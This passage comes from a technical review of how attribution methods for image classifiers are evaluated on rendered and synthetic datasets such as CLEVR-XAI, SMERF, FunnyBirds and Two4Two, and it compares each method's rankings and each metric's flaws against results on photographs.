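| RISE | 0.913, 0.031 | 0.823, 0.017 | 0.302, 0.039 |

All the backpropagation methods except SmoothGrad did clearly better on distance. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues blame the poor results of RISE and LIME on the unfamiliar images they create by hiding areas. RISE improved greatly when every image had a different background, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that the network had learned to ignore backgrounds, so hiding parts of a background affected it less. If so, RISE's score depends heavily on how the network was trained.

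They also hoped to identify bad methods so that researchers could drop them. The results for LIME are a poor basis for dropping it, because its maps had been close to the key when it hid whole shapes in every combination. Its settings, or the move from black to textured backgrounds, may explain its worse results here.

The best overlap is just 0.245, but this measure, like cosine similarity, gives low scores to maps that cover only part of a shape. If the key is uniform across a shape, a map spread evenly over a quarter of the shape scores 0.25.

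The comparison also makes little use of the weights, which were the point of the design. For one circle and one square of equal area, the key assigns 67% and 33% of the attribution, but a map that gave each 50% would still have an overlap of 0.83. The differences between methods in the table therefore mostly reflect noise and spread. As in XAI-TRIS, every shape is relevant, so the test can't detect a method that simply highlights shapes.

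Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used the same datasets to test evaluation metrics in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*. They trained decision trees, which predict by checking one pixel after another. The explanation of each prediction marks the pixels that the tree checked and scores each one by how well its check separated the training images.

They regarded these explanations as perfect and expected the metrics to agree. On black backgrounds, three metrics with an ideal score of 1 averaged 0.79, 0.78 and 0.22. With varied textures, the averages were 0.30, 0.49 and 0.23. A fourth metric, with an ideal score of 0, rose from 6 to 86 million.

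It is clearly a problem that the metrics disagree this much about the same explanations. But the explanations are not perfect by the metrics' standard, because their scores are based on the training images, while the metrics test a pixel's effect on one prediction. If the tree checks a pixel that is already black, a metric that paints it black will correctly find no effect.

### Two4Two and its user study

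In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people discover which attributes a network uses. Their dataset, Two4Two, shows abstract animals made of eight blocks, four for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs can slide along the spine, and it sits further in for the class Peeky than for the class Stretchy. Sixt and colleagues can also change the colours of the animal and background, the animal's posture, and the shape of the blocks, from cubes to spheres.

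For a narrow range of leg positions, the two classes, Peekies and Stretchies, were equally likely. Stretchies in that range were more often red and Peekies more often blue, so colour helped the network predict the class. The shape of the blocks was related to the class only where leg position already determined it. Background and posture were random.

They then measured what the trained network used by comparing pairs of images that differed in one attribute. *R*² in the table is the fraction of the variation in the output change explained by a straight-line relation with the attribute.

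| Attribute changed | Median change in output | Predictions that flipped | *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 2.49 | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 0.89 | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 0.58 | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Background colour | 0.52 | 2.6% | 0.01 |
| Rotation (yaw) | 0.67 | 3.5% | 0.00 |
| Bending | 0.61 | 3.6% | 0.00 |

The study counts block shape as relevant and posture as irrelevant, yet rotating the animal changed the network's output slightly more than changing its blocks did. Rounder blocks tend to push the output in one direction, while rotation pushes it either way. It is sensible to define a bias by a consistent direction of effect, but someone who judged posture relevant to this network would be partly right.

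None of the explanations in the study was an attribution map. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels in Two4Two, which the researchers intended as a challenge to such maps, so they chose methods that seemed more likely to give people the necessary information. Each participant saw one of three displays:

- The baseline was a grid of 50 images, sorted into five columns from "very certain" Peeky to "very certain" Stretchy. It used only the network's outputs.
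- The counterfactuals showed how an animal would have to change for the output to change. The network was invertible, so the researchers could alter its internal numbers and run it backwards to draw the new image.
- The concepts were directions in the network's internal activity, found automatically. Each came with five example images in which the relevant region was highlighted.

A pilot study in *Two4Two* (2021) tested a baseline of this kind on 30 people. Of these, 83% identified the limb position, but only 43% found the colour bias. In a further test with the new baseline, Sixt and colleagues recruited 50 people and kept 43. Of those kept, 86% identified the legs and 49% identified the colour, so better explanations could still improve the results.

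The main study had 240 participants, who all had an academic degree but no specialist knowledge. They watched tutorial videos, passed comprehension tests and judged each attribute relevant or irrelevant, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed serious misunderstandings, which left 192. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

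| Display | People | Legs | Colour | Block shape | Background | Posture | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 71 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 84.5 |
| Concepts | 59 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

The overall difference between counterfactuals and the baseline was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals did help people find the legs and the colour bias, but they also made people more likely to wrongly think that the background mattered. The researchers had not planned these single-attribute comparisons, though they corrected for the number of tests.

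Some people mistakenly judged the background relevant because the counterfactual images changed it slightly, by 0.045 on average compared with 0.662 for the legs. Of the 21 people who noticed this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. The size of a visible change was also a poor guide to how much the network relied on an attribute, since block shape changed more than colour (0.624 against 0.440) although the network relied more on colour.

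Participants shown concepts did worse than guessing on every attribute. Of the three displays, concepts are the most like an attribution map because they highlight regions, and several participants had trouble working from location alone. One expected only the legs and the spine to be highlighted but found that "every image had minimally the entire animal highlighted". Another couldn't tell whether a highlighted animal meant colour, shape or rotation. But the concepts were also only weakly related to the network's output, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.34, so the highlighting isn't the only reason for the poor results.

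Many people in all three groups expected a relevant attribute to fit every image. They saw blue animals in both classes, decided that colour couldn't matter, and so missed a bias that was only a tendency.

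## Where the test designs agree and disagree about methods

CLEVR-XAI, SMERF and FunnyBirds use different images, networks and measures, so it makes more sense to compare how each method ranked within each test than to compare scores directly. Integrated Gradients did fairly well in all three tests. Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation each did well in one test and badly in another.

The CLEVR-XAI column ranks eleven methods by attribution share on simple questions. A method passes a group of SMERF rules if its average primary share is above 0.5. The FunnyBirds column ranks mean scores on the three standard networks. It leaves out LIME and attention rollout, whose scores are undefined, and counts Integrated Gradients with absolute values as a separate method.

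| Method | CLEVR-XAI | SMERF | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | First | Passes the simple rules, barely reaches 0.5 on the complex ones | First on ViT-B/16 (Chefer LRP), not tested on the others |
| Integrated Gradients | Third | Passes the simple rules, barely reaches 0.5 on the complex ones | First on ResNet-50, second on the others |
| SmoothGrad | Fourth | Fails the simple rules | Not tested in 2023 |
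| Guided Backpropagation | Joint fifth | Fails the simple rules | Not tested |
| Gradient | Eighth | Fails the simple rules | Not tested |
| Gradient × Input | Ninth | Passes the simple rules | Last or next to last |
| Deconvolution | Tenth | Fails the simple rules | Not tested |
| Grad-CAM | Last | Passes the simple rules, drops sharply on the complex ones | First on VGG16, third on ResNet-50, fifth on ViT-B/16 |

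*Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations* (Osman, Arras and Samek, 2020), the first version of the CLEVR-XAI paper, compared only LRP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input, and ranked them in that order. The later version added the other methods and kept these three in the same order.

These ranks are based on averages, and individual maps vary a lot. The share for Integrated Gradients has a standard deviation of 0.27 across questions, which is twice its average lead over Guided Backpropagation. SmoothGrad put 3% of its attribution on the target in one published example and 75% in another.

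### Backgrounds that match the baseline

The results for Integrated Gradients agree partly because its baseline matched the backgrounds in both CLEVR-XAI and SMERF. With a black baseline, it would have ranked ninth instead of third in CLEVR-XAI.

FunnyBirds provides better evidence for Integrated Gradients. Its correctness and contrastivity scores use only the attribution on the bird's parts, so a method can't raise them by giving the background no attribution. Integrated Gradients scored very well on contrastivity but poorly on correctness, which depends on how the method ranks the parts.

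The background may also explain why Gradient × Input passed SMERF's simple rules but did badly elsewhere, since the method can give attribution to CLEVR-XAI's grey pixels but not to SMERF's black ones. Arras and colleagues expect it would have done better if they had shifted the pixel values to average zero, which would have put the grey floor close to 0, but they didn't test this.

LRP did well with different propagation rules in the two tests. LRP with the epsilon rule did very badly in CLEVR-XAI, but it was the only method to succeed in every bucket of a complex decision rule in SMERF.

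The mathematics suggests a reason. Suppose each unit *j* in one layer has a relevance equal to its activity *z*ⱼ times its gradient *g*ⱼ. If the epsilon rule's constant is negligible, a unit *i* in the layer below receives

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ/*z*ⱼ) × *z*ⱼ*g*ⱼ = *z*ᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*g*ⱼ,

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight between the units. The last sum is unit *i*'s own gradient, so its relevance is again activity times gradient. The same holds at every layer down to the pixels, provided the network consists of weighted sums and rectifiers. The epsilon rule then gives the same map as Gradient × Input and benefits from a black background in the same way. The match wasn't exact in SMERF, since Gradient × Input didn't succeed in every bucket of that complex rule.

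### Why Grad-CAM's rank changes so much

Object size has a large effect on Grad-CAM. In CLEVR-XAI, its top-K overlap averaged 0.17 on all simple questions and 0.55 on targets of more than 1,000 pixels, where it matched the plain gradient. The median rose from 0.01 to 0.58.

This doesn't prove that Grad-CAM finds the right object once the object is large enough for its coarse grid. A map that always peaked on the largest object in the scene would also score well whenever the question was about that object. Researchers could separate the two explanations by checking how much attribution a large object gets when the question is about something else.

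Resolution may also have lowered Grad-CAM's scores on SMERF's complex rules. Kim and colleagues used three convolutional layers for the simple rules and four for the complex ones, and each layer halves the grid. An image 64 pixels wide is reduced to about 8 by 8 cells in the smaller network and 4 by 4 in the larger one, where each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. If Grad-CAM highlighted only the cell containing the large box, 100 of the cell's 256 pixels would fall on the box, a share of 0.39, which is below the pass mark.

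That is a conjecture, and it can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell on the complex rules when Kim and colleagues used AlexNet and VGG16 for both groups.

For FunnyBirds, Hesse and colleagues suggest that coarse maps and small parts made Grad-CAM and RISE less complete, but they didn't test this. Something else also seems to affect Grad-CAM, because its mean score was 0.20 lower on ViT-B/16 than on VGG16, even though ViT-B/16's 16-pixel patches give it a grid about as fine as VGG16's. Most of the drop was in contrastivity, which fell from 0.93 to 0.48.

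The architecture therefore affects attribution results through more than its resolution. FunnyBirds provides direct evidence of this because it used the same images and measures for every network. In CLEVR-XAI, the network takes in the question late, which must also limit Grad-CAM, but nobody has measured by how much.

The best method can also change with the measure, even when the network and images stay the same. On VGG16, Grad-CAM beat Integrated Gradients overall because it ordered the parts better, with a correctness of 0.75 against 0.67. But it scored lower on completeness, the dimension closest to the location scores of CLEVR-XAI and SMERF, at 0.91 against 0.95. RISE showed a larger split on the transformer, where it had the highest correctness of any method but a completeness 0.10 below that of Integrated Gradients.

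Grad-CAM came last in CLEVR-XAI even though Arras and colleagues tried it at three points in the last convolutional block and reported the best result. They also left out the questions for which Grad-CAM's map was zero everywhere.

### Guided Backpropagation and the pass mark

Some of the disagreement over Guided Backpropagation arises because CLEVR-XAI ranks methods against each other, while SMERF sets a pass mark. In CLEVR-XAI, Guided Backpropagation had a top-K overlap of 0.53, level with Integrated Gradients and behind only the two versions of LRP. That overlap converts to an IoU of about 0.36. Kim and colleagues require 0.5 when they use IoU, so maps of the same quality would count as good in CLEVR-XAI but fail in SMERF.

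Its attribution share of 0.58 would have passed, but that figure benefits from squaring. Kim and colleagues compute the share from the raw scores.

Differences in how the tests combine colour channels could widen the gap. Kim and colleagues average a pixel's three channel scores before computing IoU, while Arras and colleagues take the largest absolute value before computing top-K overlap. A pixel with scores of 5, −3 and −2 would get 0 in SMERF and 5 in CLEVR-XAI. Averaging could therefore hide pixels that matter, but nobody has rescored the SMERF maps to find out how often this happens.

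Differences in settings explain much of the disagreement about SmoothGrad. Without tuning, it would have done barely better in CLEVR-XAI than the plain gradient, which also failed on SMERF's simple rules. Kim and colleagues didn't tune any of the methods they tested in SMERF.

None of this fully explains why Guided Backpropagation failed in every SMERF bucket with both relevant and irrelevant objects while Integrated Gradients mostly passed. One possible reason is that CLEVR-XAI gives the question to the network as an input. Changing the question changes which units are active, and Guided Backpropagation sends signals back only through active units. Its map could therefore change with the question while hardly depending on which answer it is explaining.

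Unlike CLEVR-XAI, SMERF has no questions. The letter and the boxes are all in the image, and only the learned weights determine which of them matter. A method that depends mainly on which units are active could therefore do well on CLEVR-XAI and badly on SMERF.

This is also a conjecture. The target sensitivity measure in FunnyBirds could test it, because it changes only the species to be explained, but Hesse and colleagues didn't include Guided Backpropagation in their comparison.

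### The dispute with randomisation tests

Other researchers have judged attribution methods without rendered scenes, and their results differ even more from those of CLEVR-XAI. In the best-known example, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared each new map with the original. A map that barely changes can't depend much on what the network learned.

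The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed the randomisation test, while Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In CLEVR-XAI, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM were among the better methods, the plain gradient was mediocre and Grad-CAM was last. The results on SMERF's simple rules match those of the randomisation test for Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation but not for the plain gradient. Kim and colleagues note that even the methods that passed the randomisation test fail in some of their buckets.

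In the first version of the CLEVR-XAI paper, before they had tested Guided Backpropagation, Arras and colleagues accepted randomisation as a first sanity check that couldn't measure quality. In the later version, they suspect that the test is too far from the prediction task and prone to artefacts, because it changes the network. Their own test leaves the network and the images as they were in training.

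In *When Explanations Lie* (2020), Sixt, Granz and Landgraf argue that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP ignore a network's upper layers because the signals converge to a fixed pattern as they travel back through the network. Arras and colleagues reply that the maps do find the target in their 12-layer network, and more accurately when the network is more confident. They suggest that this convergence may dominate only in much deeper networks.

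Both replies are weak because a map can highlight the right object without reflecting the network. A program that ignored the network, read the question, looked up the target in the scene description and highlighted it would get a perfect score in CLEVR-XAI. It would fail the randomisation test, because its map would stay the same however many weights a researcher randomised. A program that used the weights only to generate meaningless noise would pass the randomisation test but score at chance level in CLEVR-XAI.

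The two tests therefore check different things, and a good method has to pass both. High scores on CLEVR-XAI don't make up for failing the randomisation test, if that test was sound.

### The 2024 reassessment

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the original randomisation test was flawed. They describe three problems:

- The original procedure rescales each map by its smallest and largest values, which vary almost arbitrarily between methods. Taking absolute values also discards information.
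- Randomising from the output backwards leaves the lower layers intact, so their features still pass through the network. Even a faithful map may then change little.
- The measures of similarity favour noisy maps.

Noise can make a map seem to respond to new weights even when its signal hasn't changed. Suppose the maps from before and after the weights change contain the same signal, with variance *s*, plus independent noise with variance *n*. Their correlation is *s*/(*s* + *n*), which is only 0.5 if the signal and the noise are equally strong.

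To reduce this effect, Hedström and colleagues average each map over 50 noisy copies of the image and randomise the layers starting from the input. Averaging made the plain gradient and SmoothGrad look clearly worse and hardly affected Guided Backpropagation or LRP with the positive rule. But the largest gap in similarity between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The noise that averaging removes therefore explains about a tenth of the gap.

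The order of the layers mattered more. When Hedström and colleagues started from the input, the maps from Guided Backpropagation and LRP changed much more than in the original procedure. All the methods responded to the weights to some degree, so all passed the basic version of the test. Their ranking changed only slightly.

A second new test does rank Guided Backpropagation above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. It compares a map's complexity before and after randomising the whole network:

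score = (*H*after − *H*before) / *H*before.

*H* is the entropy of a histogram of the map's values with 100 bins. It is low when most pixels fall in a few bins and highest, at ln 100 (about 4.6), when the bins are equally full. A faithful map of a random network should be more complex than the original map, so a higher score is supposed to be better.

This score is also biased, because dividing by the initial entropy favours clean maps like those of Guided Backpropagation. Hedström and colleagues regard the division as a way of making methods comparable, but a noisy gradient map that starts with an entropy of 4.0 can score at most 0.15, while a clean map that starts at 1.5 can score up to 2.1. The histogram also ignores position, so the score would be 0 if randomisation moved all the attribution from a bird's beak to its feet without changing the values.

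Hedström and colleagues checked how reliably each of the three tests responds to small and large disturbances, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The original test never scored highest in 16 comparisons, but the highest scores were only 0.55 to 0.74. No attribution method was consistently best, and in some settings LRP with the epsilon rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked below random numbers.

The reassessment isn't fully independent of CLEVR-XAI. Three of its four authors work at Fraunhofer HHI, the institute behind the dataset, and Samek co-wrote the 2023 paper from which they take much of their criticism. Still, the objection about the order of the layers is convincing on its merits and greatly weakens the 2018 verdict on Guided Backpropagation. The new ranking depends too heavily on the entropy score to establish the opposite verdict.

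### Removing pixels and retraining

Remove-and-retrain, which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, produced another conflicting result. For every image, researchers erase the pixels that an attribution method scores highest, then train a new network on the altered images. If the method found the important pixels, the new network should be much less accurate. By this test, the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation were no better than choosing pixels at random.

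Arras and colleagues again object that the procedure is too disconnected from the original network, and the objection is stronger here. Suppose a network identifies a bird species by its tail, although the wings would work just as well. A perfect map highlights the tail. After researchers erase the tails, a new network learns to use the wings and is just as accurate, so the perfect map looks useless. The outline of the erased area can also reveal the species.

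Remove-and-retrain measures how much information about the class is left in the images, but that doesn't determine whether Integrated Gradients described the original network correctly.

### How closely each answer key follows the network

The masks in CLEVR-XAI and SMERF are the same for every network. An attribution map would therefore get the same score whichever of two accurate networks it explained, even if one of them also relied on shadows. Both tests need separate evidence that the network follows the rule.

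In CLEVR-XAI, Arras and colleagues rely on overall accuracy to argue that one "may reasonably assume" that the target triggered the answer. This assumption is convincing for simple questions but much weaker for complex ones.

SMERF's evidence is stronger for rules that involve several objects, because Kim and colleagues checked every combination of objects, though the ambiguous buckets remain.

Of the three tests, the correctness score in FunnyBirds is the best for checking whether a map describes a particular network. It compares the map with how that network's output changes when parts of the bird are removed. The correct map would therefore differ between a network that relied on the tail and one that relied on the wings, even if both classified every bird correctly. However, the score covers only whole parts removed one at a time.

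Measuring importance by removal may also favour methods that work by removal. RISE, which hides areas of the image, had the highest correctness on the transformer and the second highest on VGG16, although its completeness was low on both. On ResNet-50 its correctness was lower than that of Integrated Gradients, so a removal-based method doesn't always score higher. The three networks differ in too many ways for these results to show whether RISE did well because both it and the test use removal.

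## What full control costs in realism

Rendered scenes are much simpler than photographs, and some of what they leave out could change how well an attribution method scores.

### What the scenes leave out

Texture would hurt some methods more than others. Integrated Gradients would lose the advantage it had in CLEVR-XAI and SMERF, where plain backgrounds matched its baseline. Texture also adds edges, so methods that tend to trace edges would put more attribution outside the mask.

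Clutter lowers attribution share even when a map ranks the objects correctly. Suppose a map gives 10 points to the relevant object and 1 point to every other object. With two other objects, the share is 10/12, or 0.83, but with 20 it is 10/30, or 0.33.

A mask of the object is incomplete if the network also uses an unknown cue, such as a watermark or a camera's typical blur. Shadows could cause the same problem in CLEVR-XAI. Removal tests handle this better because they measure the network's output, but only if someone thinks to remove the cue.

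In photographs, parts blend into each other. A FunnyBird's wing is a separate 3D model with an exact outline, while a real bird's folded wing merges into its back. The importance assigned to a photographed wing therefore depends on where an annotator draws its outline, which matters most for methods that highlight boundaries.

The networks in CLEVR-XAI and most of SMERF are small and trained from scratch. FunnyBirds is closer to normal practice because Hesse and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and trained them further on the birds. Even so, telling apart 50 cartoon species is a much easier task for a network than sorting photographs into 1,000 classes.

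### Stadiums behind the SMERF shapes

Kim and colleagues replaced their black background with either random noise, with each colour channel between 0 and 150, or photographs of baseball stadiums. They kept the same letters, boxes and rules. With the stadium backgrounds, the networks were 99% accurate on the simple rules and 93% to 99% accurate on the complex ones.

The attribution methods did much worse with stadium backgrounds than with black ones. Every method's attribution share in its worst bucket was far below the pass mark of 0.5, even for the simple rules. Complex rules still gave lower scores than simple ones, but the gap was smaller than on black backgrounds, perhaps because the scores for simple rules had fallen so far.

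Attribution share is very sensitive to this kind of change. The large box covers 100 of the image's 4,096 pixels. If it is the only object, and a map gives each of its pixels a score of 1 and each background pixel a score of *b*, the share is

100 / (100 + 3,996*b*).

This falls to 0.5 when *b* is only 0.025. Faint attribution spread over the stadium could therefore make a method fail even if it doesn't confuse the box with the letter. Comparing the scores on the objects alone would show how much of the drop comes from each problem.

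Some of the attribution to the background may also be correct. A stadium can contain white lines and bright signs, so a network may have to use the surroundings of a white box to recognise the box. The evidence about what the model relies on is also weaker for the stadiums, because their accuracies are averaged for each rule and not reported for each bucket.

### Real backgrounds and textured parts in FunnyBirds

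Hesse and colleagues also tried real background images and textured bird parts. They report that the networks learned to ignore these additions and that the analysis was "largely unaffected", so they left both out for simplicity. They give no scores for the more realistic version, so readers can't tell whether the scores of a few methods changed while the average stayed the same.

The result is plausible, partly because attribution to the background hardly affects most of the FunnyBirds measures. If a photographic background took half of a map's attribution and every part lost the same proportion, the order of the parts and the correctness score would stay the same. Contrastivity wouldn't change if the maps for both species lost that proportion. Completeness could fall, but a lower threshold for calling a part important would make up for the loss. SMERF's attribution share would fall by half.

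### The same lesions on noise and on brain scans

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, compared two structured backgrounds. One was Perlin noise, a smooth, somewhat cloud-like random pattern, cut to the outline of a brain. The other was slices from real MRI scans. Images in one class had two round artificial lesions, each 10 pixels across, and images in the other had none. The lesions were identical on both backgrounds.

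They trained a small VGG-style network three times on each background and used the best run. The average accuracy was 98.3% on noise and 94.2% on the scans. They then tested eight backpropagation methods on 200 images, mostly with default settings.

More realistic backgrounds didn't always produce worse attribution maps. The plain gradient scored fairly well on both scan and noise backgrounds. LRP with its basic rule did well on the scans but less well on noise, while PatternNet did better on noise. Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background instead of highlighting the lesions.

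Budding and colleagues used three measures, one of which made almost every method look good. That measure is the probability that a random lesion pixel scores higher than a random background pixel. Two lesions cover about 157 of the image's 26,880 pixels, so a map could rank about 270 background pixels above every lesion pixel and still score 0.99. The team relied more on the other two measures, which focus on the highest-scoring pixels.

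The plain gradient, LRP and PatternAttribution also highlighted apparent lesions in images that had none, mostly on the scans. Budding and colleagues call these highlights spurious, but some may be faithful. A network has to rule out anything that resembles a lesion before it can output "no lesion", and a brain scan contains more such spots than smooth noise does.

A later design puts lesions in both classes. In *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification* (2023), every image has three to five lesions, regular in one class and irregular in the other. Gjølbye and colleagues used the same kind of images for PatternLocal. Each image now has a mask, but because the class depends on the lesions' shape, a network may need only their outlines.

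### Why the effect of realism varies

SMERF started with a blank background and used a score that counts every background pixel, so the score was bound to change a lot. The FunnyBirds scenes already had random objects, lighting and viewpoints, and their main measures mostly assess the bird. Budding and colleagues replaced one structured background with another, so some methods could improve.

The networks may also explain part of the difference. All three groups had to train new networks for the new backgrounds, and those networks may have relied on different pixels. The FunnyBirds networks had also been trained on photographs first, which may have helped them ignore the background. Nobody has separated these explanations, for example by computing attribution share on the more realistic birds.

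### Whether SMERF gives an upper bound

Kim and colleagues suggest that SMERF scores are roughly an "optimistic upper bound" on how well a method would do in real settings. They argue in their conference slides that methods do better on simpler tasks, so a method that fails these tests will be less effective on real ones. Their experiments support this, since scores fell when they made the rules more complex, added noise or used photographs.

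These experiments only made the task harder, but photographs can also make it easier. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may lower its scores on SMERF's tiny objects. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, an object of 128 by 128 pixels could exactly fill 16 cells of a 7 by 7 grid, and a map that highlighted those cells would get a share close to 1. So Grad-CAM could score higher on a real task with large objects than it does on SMERF.

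LRP's basic rule did better on the more realistic of the two backgrounds in the brain scan results, which is another reason for caution. A low score can also come from SMERF's ambiguous buckets, in which case we can't use it to judge how the method would do elsewhere.

The argument works better as a reason for caution. If a method can't distinguish a relevant box from an irrelevant letter on a black background, its users need a specific reason, such as larger objects, to expect better results on photographs.

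### Removing patches from photographs

In their 2024 work, Hesse and colleagues returned to photographs with a test called the in-domain single-deletion score. It keeps the idea behind correctness in FunnyBirds but removes squares of a fixed grid instead of bird parts. The test has four steps:

1. Divide each photograph into 16 equal patches.
2. Continue training an ImageNet network on photographs, half of them with one random patch replaced by zeros.
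3. Delete each patch of a test photograph in turn and record how far the output for the correct class falls.
4. Add up the attribution in each patch and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the falls in output.

A score of 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. The extra training makes photographs with one missing patch in-distribution. The grid also prevents the shape of the holes from revealing the answer, because every hole is square whatever the photograph contains.

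The extra training changes the network being tested, but apparently not by much. ResNet-50's accuracy on complete photographs went from 76.1% to 76.9%. When Hesse and colleagues deleted the patch whose removal did the most damage in each photograph, accuracy was 41.9% before the extra training and 54.0% after it. The probability that ResNet-50 gave to the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with an average difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG16.

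The table's results are for ResNet-50, except those for B-cos, which is a modified ResNet-50, and BagNet, which is a separate network. The FunnyBirds scores are converted to plain rank correlations.

| Method | Photographs | FunnyBirds |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of random pixel values | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.20 | 0.17 |
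| RISE | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| B-cos network | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| BagNet | 0.80 | 0.52 |

The general methods rank patches poorly, as they did bird parts. BagNet does best in both tests, by a wider margin on photographs. Replacing a patch with zeros may suit BagNet better than removing a bird part, which exposes whatever is behind the part.

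The ranking of methods hardly changed when Hesse and colleagues retrained the network or filled the holes with noise or a blurred image. It was also similar with 64 patches instead of 16 (a rank correlation of 0.90), but most methods then scored between 0 and 0.06, so the finer test distinguishes them less well.

### How far photographs and birds agree

Hesse and colleagues published scores on both photographs and rendered birds for 19 general methods and variants on ResNet-50. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores works out at about 0.67. The six best methods on photographs are among the eight best on the birds. Using SmoothGrad or absolute values lowers the score of Integrated Gradients in both tests.

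That number may understate the agreement, because many of the FunnyBirds scores are almost tied. Seven of the 19 lie within 0.013 of each other on the original scale from 0 to 1, which is less than the 0.022 by which retraining ResNet-50 changed the score of Integrated Gradients. But many of the 19 methods are variants of the same few, so they provide less evidence than 19 unrelated methods would.

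How researchers remove parts of an image seems to matter at least as much as whether the images are real. Incremental deletion, an older test on the same photographs, removes patches one at a time in order of attribution, without preparing the network for missing patches. Its ranking of attribution methods correlates at only about 0.37 with the new test's. It places the two main versions of Integrated Gradients 15th and 18th of 19, while the new test places them first and fifth.

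Some results still differ between photographs and rendered birds. Integrated Gradients works best with a baseline of zeros on the birds but with random pixel values on photographs. This surprised Hesse and colleagues, since the test on photographs also fills the missing patches with zeros. Grad-CAM's correlation is twice as high on photographs, possibly because a patch is larger than a cell of Grad-CAM's grid, while a bird's eye can be much smaller. Photographs also include patches of sky or grass, which are easier to tell from the object than five parts of a bird are to rank. Grad-CAM's result shows that scores on rendered scenes aren't always higher, but it doesn't prove that the method describes networks better on photographs.

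The results for backbones transfer less well. On photographs, most methods scored highest on VGG16 and lowest on ViT-B/16. On the birds, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and RISE had their lowest correctness on ResNet-50.

Scores on photographs also fell as ResNets grew from 18 to 152 layers, and more accurate networks generally had lower best scores. If this holds for rendered scenes, the small networks in CLEVR-XAI and SMERF make the methods look better than they would on larger networks. That would support Kim and colleagues' upper-bound argument, though for a reason unrelated to backgrounds.

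Photographs allow much less control than rendered scenes. A patch may contain half a beak, some sky and part of a branch, so its importance can't be assigned to any one of them. Nobody knows which groups of patches are enough to identify the class, so a test like the controlled synthetic data check is impossible. Removing one patch at a time still misses redundancy, and removing two together would give the network a kind of photograph it never saw in training.

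### Photorealistic rendering

Better graphics could make scenes more realistic without giving up a full description of them. *PUG* (2023), from Meta and the Quebec AI institute Mila, renders detailed scenes with Unreal Engine, software made for video games. Its animal dataset combines 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, for a total of 215,040 images. Rendering one image takes about a second on a single graphics processor.

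Because the same animal model appears in every setting, researchers can tell whether the background caused a mistake, such as when a network recognises an elephant on a road but not in a museum.

PUG's results also suggest that the explanation from FunnyBirds doesn't always apply. A ResNet-50 trained on 50 of the backgrounds was about 80% accurate on the other 14. When only 30 backgrounds were used for training, accuracy on the rest was significantly lower, even though the network was over 99% accurate on its training images. Networks therefore don't always learn to ignore realistic backgrounds, and a faithful attribution map may have to highlight them.

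The PUG experiments test robustness and the internal representations of vision-language models, not attribution methods, and nobody seems to have used PUG to test attribution methods since. PUG would suit tests that swap backgrounds or textures, but a realistic version of FunnyBirds would also need animals built from removable parts.

### Removing things with generative models

Generative models can now remove an object from a photograph and fill in a plausible background. This looks more natural than a blank patch, but it may not match what was behind the object. A renderer can remove the object and show exactly what was there.

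*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes objects from driving scenes to see how the models respond. The researchers used five human raters to compare three removal tools, and discarded edits that still revealed the object. In one kind of failure, the vehicle was gone but the red glare of its taillights remained. A renderer would remove the glare along with the lights.

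Image-editing tools can also change parts of a scene they were supposed to leave alone. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) measures how much a vision-language model's description of a scene changes when one object is removed. It warns that its editor, Nano Banana 2, may alter the image outside the marked area, and that removing larger objects may cause larger unintended changes. A model could then seem to rely on large objects because the editor changed more of the image when removing them. The researchers repeated the experiment with a very different editor and again found that the models relied more than people on an object's size and central position. This makes it less likely that one editor's unintended changes caused the result, though both editors could have the same fault.

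Both studies measure model reliance but don't score attribution maps. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) did use a generative model to test attribution in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, but they replaced content instead of removing named parts. They used Stable Diffusion to redraw the highest-scoring 10% to 50% of an image's patches as the network's second-choice class. A map does well if the prediction changes to that class.

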